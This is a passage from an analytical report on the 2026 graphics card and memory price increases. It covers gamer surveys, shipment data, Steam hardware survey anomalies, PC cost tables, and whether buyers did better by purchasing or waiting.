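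Others were angrier with the AI industry. A reader commenting on Warwick's *60% of PC gamers have no plans to build a new PC* (2026) thought AI had many downsides and almost no upsides. In November, a TechRadar columnist blamed both sides in *Abandoned by Nvidia and AMD, blamed by Sam Altman* (2026) but called AI data centres the "biggest enemy".

The two complaints overlap, because Nvidia sells many of the chips in those data centres. But people angry at Nvidia assume it could have chosen to make more gaming cards, or cheaper ones, while people angry at AI companies assume memory would have been scarce whatever Nvidia did.

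### Gamers who saw little reason to upgrade

Some gamers thought a year without new cards would make little difference to them. The owner of an RTX 3080 Ti, a high-end card from 2021, told other TechSpot readers that nothing on sale was worth the upgrade, even at MSRP. Another reader replied that the RTX 5080 was 52% faster and had launched at the same UK price of £999, but admitted that this argument depended on paying MSRP. By August the cheapest RTX 5080 in the US cost 55% more than its MSRP, which roughly cancelled out the improvement in speed for the money.

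Other people didn't need more power. One of Warwick's readers said every game he had bought recently ran fine on his current PC. A TechSpot reader priced a rebuild of his 14-year-old media server at more than A$1,600, asked himself whether the old one was causing any problems, and kept it.

Some gamers chose not to wait. Early in the year, one replaced an RX 6800 XT with a lightly used RX 9070 XT for $600 because he remembered being stuck with an ageing card during the cryptocurrency-mining shortage. Another of Warwick's readers mentioned the postponed RTX 60 series and said a stagnant market was unsurprising, because value in the shops was poor and new cards and consoles were all expected in 2028.

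### What gamers told pollsters

Bitkom, a German technology industry association, phoned 1,205 people aged 16 or over between mid-May and mid-June 2026, and 663 of them were gamers. *Steigende Hardware-Preise* (2026) reports that 37% of the gamers had postponed buying some gaming hardware that year because of higher prices, and only 11% had bought what they planned. Among those who had intended to buy something, about three in four put off at least one purchase.

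More gamers had put off buying memory (16%) than a console (9%), a graphics card (8%) or a hard drive (6%). The sample included people who play only on consoles or phones, so the share who had postponed a graphics card would be higher among PC gamers. At the time of the interviews, before the summer surge, memory had risen in price far more than graphics cards.

In a May survey of more than 1,500 Tom's Hardware readers, 60% said they would wait at least two years before building their next PC, and only 25% planned to build one within a year. Warwick took this as a sign that high prices had paralysed the market.

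The 60% figure may not be unusual, though. If everyone built a PC every five years, with builds spread evenly over time, 40% would be due for a new one in the next two years and 60% wouldn't. Five years is realistic for many people. In a spring PC Gamer poll, 47% of respondents said they left their PC unchanged for at least that long, while 42% upgraded something after two or three years. Without the same Tom's Hardware survey from an ordinary year, we can't tell how many of the 60% were waiting because of prices.

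Gamers were also delaying purchases before the pause. Outlook Respawn's *Gamers Hit Pause on GPU Upgrades Over Economic Pressure* (2025) describes a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American gamers by the web host Liquid Web. Nearly 43% had postponed or cancelled a graphics card upgrade that year, and only a quarter would spend more than $500 on one. By November 2026, $500 was not enough to buy a new RTX 5070 or any faster Nvidia card.

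A much smaller poll closed on 26 January 2026, ten days before The Information's story. Of the 55 respondents, 40% planned to delay most of their purchases and only one would buy at current prices, according to Boiling Steam's *Better to Skip a Year for PC Upgrades?* (2026). The sample is too small to show how common this attitude was, but the respondents were clearly reacting to prices and not to news of the pause.

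### What manufacturers shipped

Sales figures, at least for the spring, don't match the polls. Peddie (2026) reported in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that manufacturers shipped 12.5 million graphics cards in the second quarter, 6.6% more than a year earlier, in a quarter when shipments normally fall. Sales of high-end cards rose sharply even as prices went up, and Peddie suggested that people were rushing to buy before prices rose further.

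Retailers, by contrast, told TechSpot in July that sales were slow. Both accounts could be right. Peddie counts cards when manufacturers ship them, so his total includes cards still in distributors' warehouses. Some distributors and shops may have been stocking up before the next price increase, and AI users may have bought many of the expensive cards.

Shipments then fell 9.9% to 11.2 million in the third quarter, according to Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026), and were 6.6% lower than a year earlier. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026) attributes the drop to weaker demand after the buying spree. The jump in prices in August fits this explanation, but a shortage of cards would also reduce shipments.

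The two quarters totaled 23.7 million cards. The published growth rates imply almost exactly the same total for the same six months of 2025. This supports Peddie's theory that some people had bought early, and it suggests that buyers as a whole had changed the timing of their purchases more than the number of cards they bought.

Sales of complete PCs seem to have held up less well than sales of graphics cards. Shipments of desktop processors fell 33% in the year to the second quarter, while shipments of graphics cards rose. Many desktop processors go into office PCs, so gamers can't account for the whole fall. But the difference is what we would expect if people were putting new cards into their existing PCs, and it fits Bitkom's finding that twice as many German gamers had put off buying memory as had put off buying a graphics card.

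### What the Steam survey shows

Every month Valve, which runs Steam, collects hardware details from users who agree to take part. In July the most common GPU was the five-year-old RTX 3060, in 3.88% of the PCs surveyed, according to *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* (Lilly, 2026).

The newer RTX 5070 led in February, September and November. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) notes that the card's first two leads coincided with large increases in users who had set Steam to Simplified Chinese, so the survey may have reached more PCs in China in those months. The November result is more reliable because the mix of languages barely changed. That month, the RTX 5070 was in 3.68% of PCs, compared with 3.57% for the RTX 3060 and 1.68% for the RX 9070 XT, AMD's most common separate card. Every desktop RTX 50 card in the top 15 also gained a little, so some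 gamers were still moving to RTX 50 cards after the summer price rises, whether they bought the card alone or in a new PC.

The survey's VRAM figures are much harder to trust. In April, about half of users had more than 8GB, according to *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (Andreadis, 2026). In July, 16GB overtook 8GB as the most common amount, at 25.90% against 25.32%. In November, the share with 16GB fell by more than nine points in a single month, to about 17%, while 8GB rose to 35.01% and 12GB to 20.81%. *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) gives the same November figures.

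Roughly one gamer in eleven can't have swapped a 16GB card for a smaller one within a month, and the shares of individual cards show no such change. TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug, which Valve has not confirmed. In February, Valve admitted to an earlier error in which it misreported the VRAM of some cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards*. So the VRAM figures can't show whether high prices pushed gamers towards 8GB cards.

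The October survey has a similar problem. The share of PCs with 32GB of main memory fell by more than 5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops*. It is unlikely that so many people removed memory from their PCs. The survey more likely reached a different group of users after September's spike.

### The price of a whole PC

Anyone building a new PC had to pay more for several parts at once. The table shows the estimated US cost of a mid-range PC with an RTX 5070, 32GB of DDR5 memory and 1TB of storage. The card prices are the lowest in-stock price in November 2025 and the best Black Friday offer in 2026.

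Warwick put the price of 32GB of memory at $360 around mid-2026. DDR5 prices had more than quadrupled between November 2025 and July 2026, so similar memory would have cost about $90 in November. The table includes $800 in both years for everything else, including the processor, motherboard, storage, case and power supply.

| Part | November 2025 | November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | $480 | $839 | $359 |
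| 32GB of DDR5 | about $90 | $360 | about $270 |
| Everything else | $800 | $800 | – |
| Total | about $1,370 | about $2,000 | about $630 |

On these figures, the PC's price rose 46%, and the graphics card accounted for 57% of the increase. The card's real share was probably smaller, because storage prices rose too. Warwick wrote that most solid-state drives weren't much cheaper than the $360 memory. If the drive's price had risen by $100, the card's share would have been 49%.

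Memory may also have cost more than $360 by November. If prices rose as much as analysts warned in July, 32GB would have cost between $655 and $756. The card would then account for only 35% to 39% of the total increase.

Most of the card's price increase came late. By July, the cheapest RTX 5070 had risen by only $120 since November, while the memory had risen by about $270, so memory was the bigger obstacle for someone building a whole PC in the first half of 2026.

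Ready-built PCs were surprisingly competitive, at least when on sale. GamesRadar+'s *The best Black Friday deal on an RTX 5070 Ti rig* lists two versions of an Asus gaming PC at Best Buy on 25 November.

| | RTX 5070 version | RTX 5070 Ti version |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| Usual price | $2,700 | $3,500 |
| Storage | 1TB | 2TB |
| Processor | Slightly older | AMD Ryzen 7 |

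The cheaper version cost about as much as the estimated price of its parts, so the buyer paid almost nothing extra for assembly. If memory had risen to $655 or more, Asus was selling the PC for less than its parts would cost in shops. Large PC makers buy in bulk and may have bought their memory earlier. Building the PC would still have been much cheaper than buying it at the usual price of $2,700, unless memory had risen that much.

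GamesRadar+ wrote that the RTX 5070 Ti was selling for well over twice its $750 launch price, which would be more than half the cost of the $2,800 PC. That is also far more than the $1,050 TechSpot found in August, so GamesRadar+ may have meant a typical listing rather than the cheapest one.

Neither PC was a good deal for someone who only needed a faster card. Putting an $839 RTX 5070 into an existing PC cost less than half as much as buying the cheaper Asus, if the old processor and power supply could support it. GamesRadar+ advised readers who wanted a new PC but didn't need one to keep the one they had.

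### Consoles, handhelds and cloud gaming

PC gamers couldn't avoid the effects of the memory shortage by switching to a console. In *The Future of Gaming is Higher Prices and Fewer Discs*, S&P Global analyst Neil Barbour discussed how shortages of memory and storage were raising console prices (Barbour, 2026). By August, Sony had added $150 to the price of the PlayStation 5, but the price of an RTX 5060 rose by $170 between November 2025 and November 2026. The console had therefore become cheaper relative to a gaming PC.

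Valve's Steam Machine, a small gaming PC meant mainly for use with a TV, went on sale shortly before July with what TechSpot called "a terrible price tag". In November the share of Steam users on SteamOS, the operating system of the Steam Machine and Valve's handheld Steam Deck, rose by 0.59 points to 0.91%. Some of that rise could be people buying Valve's hardware instead of an ordinary gaming PC, but the same month's VRAM figures are a reason to treat a sudden jump with caution. The shortage also affects the cost of handhelds, since they need memory and storage.

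Players can avoid buying a graphics card by using cloud gaming, which runs the game on a GPU in a data centre and streams the video to them over the internet. One TechSpot reader suspected that Nvidia wanted the shortage to push gamers towards GeForce Now, its cloud service. There is no evidence that this was a motive, but higher card prices do make a subscription more attractive. Spread over four years, an RTX 5070 cost $10 a month at its November 2025 price and about $17.50 at the Black Friday price a year later, ignoring electricity and resale value. Players with slow connections may still prefer to own a card.

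### Nvidia's sale at QuakeCon

Nvidia offered some gamers cards at their launch prices at QuakeCon, a gaming festival in Texas that opened on 6 August, just as American prices were rising sharply. TechRadar's *More hefty GPU price hikes are rumored* reported that visitors could buy Nvidia's own Founders Edition versions of three cards at its booth.

| Card | QuakeCon price | Cheapest in US shops, August | Saving |
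|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | $549 | $800 | $251 |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $1,550 | $551 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $4,900 | $2,901 |

Only people who were already in Texas or could get there quickly could save money in the sale. TechRadar guessed that the cards would sell out in minutes. A buyer could also have resold an RTX 5090 for a large profit. The sale could not lower prices elsewhere, and the cards that customers could buy from home stayed as expensive as before.

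### Whether to buy or wait

In July, TechSpot advised anyone who needed a new card to buy soon, because retailers were already paying more for their next deliveries. It advised everyone else to keep their old card until a new generation arrived, since they might as well get something faster if prices were going to stay high.

Darren Allan of TechRadar was more eager for people to buy. On 5 August, in *Oh, great, GPU prices could climb again*, he recommended buying immediately, especially AMD's mid-range cards. On 26 September, in *Some gamers are still wondering whether to wait for a GPU bargain* (2026), he strongly advised against waiting, addressing Reddit users who had found a decent offer but wondered whether Black Friday would bring a better one.

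TechSpot's commenters were just as divided. One told owners of older cards to upgrade as soon as possible after seeing the RTX 5080 go from $1,200 to $1,500. Another thought the AI bubble was already starting to burst and prices would fall, as they had after earlier shortages.

The next table shows how much more a US buyer would have paid by waiting until the end of November 2026, based on the cheapest card each time.

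| Could have bought in | RTX 5060 | RTX 5070 | RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $170 | $359 | $819 |
| April 2026 | $130 | $209 | $499 |
| July 2026 | $120 | $239 | $549 |
| August 2026 | $10 | $39 | $249 |

TechSpot's advice to people who needed a card was therefore very good. It had also named the RTX 5070 as probably the best choice in Nvidia's range, and that card's price rose 40% over the next four months. Allan's advice in August was also right, but his American readers had only a few days to act before prices jumped. Most of the price increase for the RTX 5060 and RTX 5070 had happened by the middle of the month.

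His September advice about Black Friday was right, as the sales brought no real bargains, but buyers of those two cards who waited paid little more. The exception was the RTX 5090, which buyers could get for about $2,800 less by waiting from late October to mid-November.

It is too early to judge the advice to wait for the next generation. People who followed it have saved the price of a new card so far, but if the RTX 60 series arrives in 2028, they will have kept using their old cards for at least a year and a half after TechSpot's July article. They are also counting on being able to afford the new cards.
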